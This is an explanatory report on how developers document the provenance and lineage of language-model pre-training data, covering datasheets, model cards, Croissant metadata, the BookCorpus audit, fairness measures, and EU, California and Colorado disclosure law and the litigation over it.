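# Documentation of pre-training data for language models: what developers disclose, how to check it, and how fine-tuning is used against inherited bias

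## What are data provenance and lineage, and what does documentation of them look like?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from examples. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, the examples come from a very general corpus of mostly web pages, along with books, computer code, encyclopaedias and other collections. Documentation of pre-training data is the written record of where the text came from, on what terms, and how the provider (the organisation that develops the model and places it on the market) selected and changed it before training.

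Documentation of provenance and lineage matters because almost nobody can inspect the data directly. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a research survey by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), reports that FineWeb, a public corpus of refined web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. No person could read that much. For most commercial models, the corpus is not public, so deployers (organisations that use a model in their own products or decisions) depend on what the provider has documented and is willing to share, or on what the law requires it to publish.

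### From a web page to a model

Suppose that in 2019 a midwife in Lagos publishes a blog post about night shifts. Most of it is in English, a few lines are in Nigerian Pidgin, and two other websites copy it. The post goes through the usual steps, although providers vary their order.

A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, requests the post and stores the server's reply with the address and the time. Many providers don't crawl the web themselves and start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) points out that Common Crawl does not filter for copyright status, personal information or quality. Any such filtering has to happen in later steps.

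Extraction turns the page's code into plain text. The software has to separate the article from menus, advertisements and readers' comments, and one extraction program can keep a line such as "By Ngozi, midwife" that another drops. Dropping it removes the easiest clue to who wrote the text. The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier estimates the probability that the text is English and the provider keeps whatever scores above a threshold. The Pidgin lines might lower the post's score from 0.95 to 0.60, and a threshold of 0.65 would then exclude it.

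If the post survives, it goes through quality filters. Some are simple rules about length, repeated lines or banned words, and a list meant to catch pornography can flag a midwife's anatomical vocabulary. Others are classifiers that score how closely a text resembles writing the provider regards as good, and they can remove some groups' writing more often than others'. Deduplication then removes exact copies, which share a fingerprint calculated from the text, and near copies, which share many of the same word sequences. One of the three versions of the post remains, quite possibly a copying site's version, with an address and date that are wrong for the original.

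Mixing sets the proportion of training data that comes from each source. These proportions are called the data mixture. If encyclopaedia articles make up 2% of the available text and the provider sets their share at 6%, each article appears three times as often in training as it would if text were drawn at random from the pool. Tokenisation splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a Pidgin word may be split into several. Pre-training runs the model over the tokens and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make each next token more probable. After that, the midwife's post exists in the model only as tiny changes to those numbers. Hohensinner and colleagues note that the parameters do not link back to the training data by default.

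Post-training covers all training after pre-training that shapes the model's behaviour, such as training on example instructions and answers. Some post-training data now comes from other language models, and Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this adds a second layer of unknown sources.

| Step | A complete record | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Address, time, server's reply, licence or terms on that day | Evidence of origin and permission, since the live page may change or vanish |
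| Extraction | Software, version, settings, the raw page itself | Any way to redo the step or see what it cut |
| Language identification | Classifier, threshold, scores, removals by language | The extent to which dialect and mixed-language text dropped out |
| Quality filtering | Every rule and classifier, reference texts, removals by source, a sample of rejects | Sight of what the corpus leaves out |
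| Deduplication | Method, similarity threshold, all addresses of merged copies | The original author's address, and with it a way to act on a removal request |
| Mixing | Share and number of repeats for each source | The weight of each source in training |
| Tokenisation | Tokeniser version, the text behind its vocabulary, tokens per source | The link between token counts and documents |
| Pre-training | Order of the data, number of passes, saved intermediate models | A way to relate a change in the model to what it had just processed |
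| Post-training | Datasets, their human or machine authors, instructions to raters | The means to tell later additions from what pre-training left behind |

An empty quality-filter row is probably the most serious gap, because a rejected page leaves no trace in the finished corpus. Developers do leave rows empty. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, describe dataset preparation as a series of ad hoc transformations, many of which nobody can later recover, so a second attempt comes out slightly different from the first. They explain that detailed logging slows the work down and takes effort to set up, while the benefit arrives late, if the developer notices it at all.

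### Provenance and lineage

The first row of the table is mainly about provenance and the others are mainly about lineage, but publications differ on where the boundary lies. Hohensinner and colleagues say that provenance tracks the origin and creation of data, that lineage tracks its transformation over time, and that treating the words as synonyms is a mistake. FAIRsFAIR's *Metadata includes provenance information about data creation or generation* (2020), a criterion for assessing research data, treats them as synonyms. Darapaneni and colleagues treat provenance as the broader record, which includes lineage, licensing, ethical sourcing and legal admissibility.

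Here, provenance means the record of where data came from, who made it and on what terms it was obtained. Lineage means the record of what happened to the data between its source and the model, such as filtering, deduplication and mixing. The distinction is useful because a provider can have one record without the other. The Pile, an 825-gibibyte English corpus, included Books3, a collection that Darapaneni and colleagues trace to a shadow library (an unauthorised online store of books). A complete lineage record for Books3 would not resolve the problem with its origin. Conversely, a provider might have the address and licence of every page but not know which pages its filters removed.

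Darapaneni and colleagues argue that provenance matters more than lineage for a model trained on a web crawl. They are right about copyright, but the argument does not carry over to bias, because lineage covers which dialects a threshold excluded and how often a source repeats.

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a common vocabulary for both kinds of record. It uses fixed relations to connect entities (a file, a page), activities (a crawl, a filtering run) and agents (a person, an organisation, a piece of software). The midwife's extracted text would be an entity *derived from* the crawled page, *generated by* an extraction run and *attributed to* the provider. Recording these relations for each step would let an auditor trace the training file back to the page.

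### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

The older documents are written by people for people, and what distinguishes them is the questions their writers have to answer.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a form of documentation that focuses on the people behind the text. A data statement should give the reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety (English as spoken in Palo Alto, for instance, rather than just English), and the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the "speakers", who include writers. It should give the same details about the annotators, who label the data, and should also record the time, place and intended audience of the text. A dataset built from older ones should include their data statements as a provenance appendix. Papers that only use a dataset can include a short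 version of 60 to 100 words. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers failed to name the language under study, which always appeared to be English.

Bender and Friedman concede that precise demographic information may be unavailable for web text. They recommend that the writer say so, because noting that information is missing is more informative than leaving it out. For a pre-training corpus, most of the form would consist of such notes.

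Datasheets cover more of a dataset's life. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Dataset creators explain, for example, whether the dataset is a sample and, if so, of what, whether the people in it consented, and whether anyone saved the raw data alongside the cleaned version. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers, and Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process because part of the purpose is to make creators think before they collect data.

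They also acknowledge that a datasheet does not replace provenance or version tracking and does not verify what a dataset contains. A datasheet is the creator's own account, so anyone who doubts it needs other evidence.

Model cards describe the trained model instead of its data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The longer documents that providers now publish with language models, often called system cards, descend from this format. The format focuses on performance broken down by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper cites a lawsuit that Black women lost against General Motors in 1976.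 The court reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. In fact, the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men, so separate totals by sex and by race did not reveal that Black women were excluded.

Model cards are much weaker on training data. The prompt for that section begins with the caveat that the information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and the fallback is a minimum such as the distribution of various factors in the data. A provider can therefore complete a model card in good faith and reveal almost nothing about pre-training.

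### Machine-readable records

Croissant is a metadata format for software that has to assemble thousands of files, a task for which a ten-page datasheet is little help. It extends schema.org, the vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. *Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced the format, divides a description into four layers, beginning with general facts such as name and version. The industry consortium MLCommons released version 1.1 in early 2026, which added provenance in PROV's terms. A provenance statement can apply to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) describes a data file as the product of a web crawl of October 2023, attributed to the Common Crawl Foundation.

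Files can also carry a checksum, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A deployer or auditor can use it to test mechanically whether the file they have is the one the metadata describes, which no datasheet allows. They can't use it to check whether the description is true.

About 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons (2026), and large repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle embed it. The figure does not show how many datasets document their provenance, because Croissant recommends provenance statements but does not require them. The required fields are basic, including name, description, licence, creator, publication date and files. A repository can also infer metadata from an existing data card, so a Croissant file may hold no more information than the card. The count covers datasets on public repositories, where a provider's final training mixture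 seldom appears.

The Data & Trust Alliance, whose members are mostly large companies that buy and use data, developed its Data Provenance Standards from the customer's perspective. Nineteen members, including American Express, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0 in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the standards' eight headings as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. Lineage is one part of a provenance record here, as it is in wider usage. IBM tried the standards in its own data clearance process, though it had also helped write them. A committee at the standards body OASIS Open has since adopted version 1.0.0 as the basis for a general standard, with tags down to individual tables and columns.

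### An after-the-fact datasheet: BookCorpus

All these formats work best when the people collecting the data fill them in at the time. Anyone who documents a dataset later rarely knows much about how its creators collected and preprocessed it, as *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) observes of translation data. The best-known attempt to document a dataset later is for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels from the website Smashwords. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT made it to match books with films. Developers later used it in training more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. Its creators had documented it with one short paragraph and six summary statistics.

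Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, answered every question in the datasheet format. The official download was no longer available, so they got the dataset's files from its creators' website through a security vulnerability, which they reported. The word and sentence totals matched the published ones exactly.

Bandy and Vincent found that only 7,185 of the 11,038 reported books were distinct. After noticing repeated filenames, they compared the files automatically and read the five doubtful cases by hand. They found 2,930 books that appeared more than once, most of them twice and six of them five times. The copies were in different genre folders, so a novel listed as both romance and science fiction was counted twice. Another 98 files were empty, and 655 were shorter than the stated minimum of 20,000 words, which suggests that many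 had lost part of their text.

Romance accounted for 26.1% of the files in BookCorpus, against 16.0% of the books in the Smashwords catalogue in 2021. The comparison is rough, because the first figure includes duplicates and the catalogue dates from seven years later, but romance was clearly overrepresented. The dataset also included books that forbade redistribution. One sentence forbidding it, whether commercial or not, appeared 111 times, and a similar one appeared 109 times. Of the 2,680 books that Bandy and Vincent could match to current listings, 406 were no longer free. A writer who heard about the collection from *The Guardian* in 2016 said "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

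The datasheet gives "Unknown" for who collected the data, over what period, and whether anyone kept the raw files. The separate book files contain about 173 million fewer words than the combined text. Bandy and Vincent could not fully explain the difference, or be certain that their copy was the version used to train BERT. A retrospective datasheet can therefore recover much of a dataset's composition if somebody still has the files, but much less of its lineage.

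### What counts as bias

Bandy and Vincent mention one romance in the collection that Smashwords tags "alpha male" and "submissive female", and suggest that such books could contribute to gender discrimination in models. Testing this suggestion requires a definition of the harm. Bender and Friedman use "bias" only for systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly, and they distinguish three origins: society's existing prejudices, technical choices, and use of a system on a population it wasn't designed for. Below, "inherited bias" means a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes social groups that stems from its pre-training. Whether a particular difference is also unfair has to be argued separately.

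How a model describes people and how it treats them are separate matters. A model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman gives a stereotyped description, but it isn't deciding who gets a job. A model that shortlists fewer women than equally qualified men makes unequal decisions, though the text it writes may be free of stereotypes. Stereotyped descriptions can lead to unequal decisions. Bender and Friedman cite a system for rating the tone of reviews that scored Mexican restaurants too low because the word "Mexican" appeared near negative words in its training text. But a good result on a test of a model's descriptions is no evidence about its decisions, or the reverse.

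There are several measures for decisions, and they can conflict. For example, two models might each screen 100 men and 100 women for a job, where 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified.

| Shortlisted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: qualified applicants | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Model A: unqualified applicants | 2 of 40 (5%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Model A: total | 50% | 50% |
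| Model B: qualified applicants | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Model B: unqualified applicants | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Model B: total | 52% | 38% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, whatever people's qualifications. Model A meets this requirement, but model B does not. Equalised odds requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group (the true positive rate), and that unqualified people do too (the false positive rate). Model B meets both conditions. Model A fails the second because an unqualified woman is six times as likely to be selected as an unqualified man.

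No adjustment would let model B meet both standards and remain useful. If *q* is the qualified share of a group, the group's selection rate is TPR × *q* + FPR × (1 − *q*), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) × (*q* for men − *q* for women), here 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or the model cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones. Anyone who reports that a model is fair has therefore chosen a measure of fairness. Equalised odds also requires a reliable record of who was qualified, which past hiring decisions may not provide.

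A counterfactual test does not need that record. The tester runs each of the 200 applications twice, changing only the words that indicate the applicant's group, for example by replacing "Emily" with "James" and "she" with "he". Suppose the outcome changes for 10 applications, and in 8 of those the applicant gets through only as a man. The changed words caused those differences, because everything else stayed the same. The test cannot detect bias based on details it leaves unchanged. A career break or a degree from a women's college appears in both versions, so a model that marks people down for those will still pass.

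## What must providers disclose by law, and to whom?

Datasheets, model cards and Croissant files are voluntary, but EU law requires providers to document the training data of any new general-purpose AI model placed on the market since August 2025. California has required a public description of training data since January 2026, and a Colorado law due to take effect in January 2027 will require developers to give deployers some information. None of these laws guarantees deployers anything close to a complete record of provenance and lineage. Under the EU rules, only the authorities are entitled to some of the details most relevant to bias.

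### Who receives what under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and include most large language models, to prepare three sets of information. The first is the public summary (Article 53(1)(d)). The second is documentation for "downstream providers", meaning firms that build the model into their own AI systems (Article 53(1)(b)), and Annex XII lists its contents. The third is a technical file (Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI), which the provider keeps until the AI Office asks for it. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and it can also ask on behalf of a national authority.

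Downstream providers can expect more documentation than ordinary customers. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on a language model and sells it to a hospital. The software company is a downstream provider, so it can expect the Annex XII documentation. The hospital only uses the finished tool, so under Article 53 it gets only the public summary. For anything more, it depends on what the software company passes on.

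The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is the clearest guide to who receives which details. It combines the contents of both annexes and marks the intended readers of each item. The form is part of a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code's documentation section, the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to recording at least the information in the form, but they may use their own format. The table below compares the form's items on training data with the contents of the public summary.

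| Information about training data | Public | Downstream providers | National authorities, on request | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of source | Yes, with some names | Yes, as tick boxes | Yes, as tick boxes | Yes, as tick boxes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Crawling methods and dates, and the general approach to choosing parts of large public datasets | No | Yes | Yes |
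| Amount | One of three broad bands | No | To one significant figure | To two significant figures |
| Subjects, regions and languages | Languages and types of content, other features only if readily available | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and other processing | Mainly copyright opt-outs and illegal content | General description | General description | General description |
| Measures against bias in the data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

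Downstream providers can also read the public summary, so the extra information they get about training data is mainly the description of processing. The form recommends 300 words for it and gives examples such as removing advertisements and splitting text into tokens. A model provider could write those 300 words without stating any filter thresholds or the share of text each filter removed. The software company in the example would then not learn whether a language classifier had discarded most of the Nigerian Pidgin. It also would not receive the item on bias, although it sells a tool that ranks job applicants.

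The software company can ask for more. Signatories commit to answering a downstream provider's request within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if it needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own duties under the Act. The company could argue that it needs to know how the filters treated dialect. But the commitment is subject to trade secret protection, and providers often regard their filtering methods as trade secrets, so the outcome would probably depend on how much the provider wanted the contract.

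Authorities have deeper access, but they must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and can ask only for what is strictly necessary for their task, such as assessing a high-risk system that one firm has built on another's model. Officials must keep the information they receive confidential. Signatories keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's release on the market, so an investigator can compare what a provider wrote at different times.

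The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models that meet its conditions from the documentation in both annexes, but they must still publish the summary. The exemption does not cover the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

### The public summary, field by field

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but every provider must write its public summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It does not cover documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

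In the first part, on general information, the provider identifies itself and the model, names any model it started from, and gives the date of release in the EU. It then ticks the types of data used (text, image, audio, video or other) and chooses a size band for each, based on the amount of data left after processing. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. A provider that trained on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would tick the same box as one that trained on 45 trillion tokens.

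Providers also state when they last collected data and describe the types of content (press articles, source code, social media comments and so on) and the languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official ones. They need to describe other characteristics of the data, such as regional or demographic features, only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

The second part covers sources, and the level of detail varies a great deal between them.

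Providers must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all public data of its kind, measured after processing. If a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A smaller dataset needs only a general description, even if it supplied most of what the model learned about a particular community. If the provider used only part of a large dataset, it indicates its general approach to choosing that part. This is the closest the template comes to requiring disclosure of quality filters.

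The template protects commercial confidentiality for private datasets. If rightsholders have licensed their work to the provider, the provider only has to tick "yes" and select the kind of data. It does not have to name the publisher or archive, because the Commission reasons that the rightsholders, as parties to the contract, already know. This leaves deployers, who are not parties, without that information. The provider names other private datasets only if their use is already public or it chooses to make it public. Otherwise, it describes them in general terms.

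Providers that crawl the web themselves must give the most detail. They must name their crawlers, explain how the crawlers handle paywalls and requests not to crawl, state the collection period and describe the kinds of website crawled. They must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. After a crawl of 3 million domains, a large provider would list 300,000 and a small one 1,000.

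The list would probably omit the midwife's blog from Lagos, because a personal blog contains too little text to rank in the top 10%. If the blog were on a blogging platform, the list would show only the platform's domain, since providers don't have to give full addresses. If the provider had taken the post from Common Crawl, there might be no list at all, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, and providers can give its name and a link instead of listing the domains inside it. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from a given site outside the list, but compliance is voluntary.

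Providers answer two yes-or-no questions about user data: whether they trained on people's conversations with their AI models, and whether they trained on data from their other products, such as email or social media. If they used data from other products, they describe those products in general terms. For synthetic data, they report whether they trained directly on another model's output. They name any such model that is available on the market and describe any that is not, including their own. They do not have to report using a model to clean or label data. A last category covers all other data, such as digitised paper archives and the work of paid human annotators.

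The third part covers data processing, but only where it affects legal rights. Providers describe how they respect rightsholders' requests to keep their work out of data mining, and how they remove illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The instructions exclude data selection meant to make the model more capable.

The summary mostly records the data's provenance and says little about its lineage. The notice confirms that providers do not have to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources" or the individual works. A provider could triple the weight of encyclopaedia articles, as in the earlier example, without having to change its summary.

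### Can the summary help prevent discrimination?

The Commission's notice is mostly about copyright, but the Commission also gives other purposes for the summary. For example, firms building on a model can use it to assess the diversity of the model's data and, where appropriate, take measures to protect people's rights to non-discrimination and to cultural and linguistic diversity.

The template serves that purpose best for languages. If a summary doesn't mention Maltese, a firm with many Maltese-speaking users has good reason to test the model carefully or choose another. For most other questions about diversity, the fields are optional or too coarse. Demographic information about web text is seldom readily available, as Bender and Friedman conceded when they proposed data statements, so providers can usually leave that field empty. Without proportions, a firm also cannot distinguish a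 model that got 1% of its training text from Nigerian websites from one that got 0.0001%. The summary can suggest where to test first, but a firm would need more information to choose a mitigating measure.

### Enforcement by the AI Office

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish, so a deployer using an older model may find no summary until then. These providers may leave out information that they cannot reconstruct, or that would be disproportionately burdensome to reconstruct, if they identify and justify the gaps. Providers that keep training a released model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

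The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects the documentation to be ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for downstream providers, so the software company can report a provider that does not supply its Annex XII documentation.

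The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can require corrections. It will not go through the training data work by work, or check whether a provider used a particular text. An official might notice that a provider has left out its crawlers, but would need other evidence to discover a missing dataset, perhaps from a whistleblower or from the authorities' more detailed file. The AI Office may therefore raise no objection to a summary that nobody has compared with the data.

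### California's AB 2013

California enacted its training data transparency law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that were released since the start of 2022 and are available to Californians, whether free or paid. It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and military or national security systems that only federal bodies can use. Small companies and open models are not exempt.

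Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the topics, of which there are twelve:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are acceptable
4. the types of data
5. whether intellectual property rights protect any of the material, or all of it is in the public domain
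6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
9. any cleaning or other processing, and the reason for it
10. the period of collection, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The ninth topic goes further than the EU's public template because it covers cleaning for any purpose. Otherwise, developers have more freedom under California's law, since they don't have to list domains and the law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, also points out that developers don't have to report on bias or measures against it.

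AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct. California's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement, but in January, when Sokhansanj was writing, the attorney general had not issued guidance or started enforcement.

### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It argued that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague.

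The property claim concerns trade secrets. In its complaint, xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

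Sokhansanj sees one real strength in xAI's claim. Courts ask whether a company could reasonably have expected its information to stay confidential, and AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted quite general disclosures. If the attorney general accepts them as sufficient, xAI will have to show why its own summary would need to reveal more.

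The speech dispute is mainly about how strictly a court should examine the law. xAI wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny" under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which would require California to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. California regards the summaries as factual product information of a kind that governments routinely require sellers to provide. The state's appeal brief called this "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

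xAI suggests that worries about biased AI partly motivated the law, and that this makes the required statements politically controversial instead of purely factual. Sokhansanj observes that developers do not have to report on bias, which counts against xAI's argument. It also slightly weakens California's position, because the state defends the summaries partly by saying that they help people assess where a system's biases might come from. The summaries might help, but only indirectly, through topics such as data sources and cleaning.

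On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted, and found that the company had not shown it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that he did not decide that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only temporary relief. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty to publish the summaries remains in effect.

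California's best answer to the trade-secret claim is that a general description satisfies the law. If the courts accept that answer, the law is likely to survive, but the state will find it harder to demand detailed summaries later. If California wins this way, deployers would continue to get roughly the level of disclosure they get now.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, often described as the first broad state law on AI, never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law, SB 26-189, that replaces it from 1 January 2027. The 2024 act would have imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The legislature dropped that duty, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. The new law mostly covers documentation, notices to consumers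 and human review.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that uses personal data to influence important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. A developer must give each deployer a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, its known limitations and risks, the categories of training data "to the extent known", and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers may protect trade secrets, but they must tell the deployer if they withhold information that it needs for its notices to consumers.

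These duties are owed directly to the deployer, so the hospital with the recruitment tool would be better placed in Colorado than under Article 53. However, its information would come from the company that made the tool, which may know little about the underlying model. The provider of a general-purpose model often has no duty under this law, because it is not responsible for a component that someone has built into a decision system without its knowledge. The law also excludes conversational systems that nobody markets or configures for such decisions and whose terms of use prohibit them. The toolmaker may then know no more about the pre-training data than the model's public summary contains, and the words "to the extent known" allow it to disclose only that.

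Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding, and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months. In June, the legal news site LawFuel reported that a court order in xAI's Colorado lawsuit suspends enforcement of both the new law and the old one until 14 days after the court rules on a request for an injunction. xAI is to file that request within 28 days of the state completing its rules. Companies' duties begin on 1 January, but the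 state may not be able to enforce them until later.

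## What do developers disclose about their training sources?

Most developers of leading models list broad types of training source, such as web pages, licensed archives and synthetic text. They name few specific sources and seldom say how much data came from each. A smaller group of developers, many of them European or non-profit, publishes far more, in some cases the corpus itself.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

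The widest comparison of developers' openness is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which dates from before the EU could enforce its rules. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, based on each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers collected public information, with an AI agent searching in parallel. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

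Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover acquisition, including the five largest sources of public, licensed, user-generated and synthetic data, and the pay and location of the people who write training examples. Three cover the processing methods, their purpose, and how the company carried them out. The last five cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of domains, whether any third party has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it from the description. A company can earn a point without releasing the information, because the researchers generally accept a clear statement that a contract forbids disclosure.

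The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 9 are unchanged, 36 are adapted from old ones and 55 are new. Several are deliberately stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points.

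Some companies stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data, however, was among the weakest areas in all three editions of the index, which is better evidence that disclosure about it stayed low than that it declined.

| Company | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
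| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column, which covers what the data contained, matters most for inherited bias. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored only one point there, for disclosing the size of their data, which leaves IBM and Writer as the only companies that could have disclosed their mix of languages. AI21 Labs explained almost everything about how it acquired its data but nothing about its contents. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

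Scores for data processing were also poor for at least some of the best-known companies. Anthropic earned at most three points across all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs. The table shows all three, so Anthropic earned none for describing its filters.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

The EU's public summary was meant to make all providers disclose a common minimum. OpenAI answered nearly every field in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's EU release on 3 September, but still disclosed little about the data.

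OpenAI states that the model is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. It adds that the information applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a deployer who uses a later release may have to rely on the same document. OpenAI ticks the highest size band for all four types of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video.

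OpenAI names only English and describes the rest as "substantial representation across EU official languages and other languages from around the world". A firm with Maltese-speaking users could not learn from this how much Maltese the model saw, even though Maltese is an official EU language. Under other characteristics, where a provider could describe regional or demographic features, OpenAI writes that the corpus "aims to provide" broad coverage, which is a statement of intent that nobody can check against a number.

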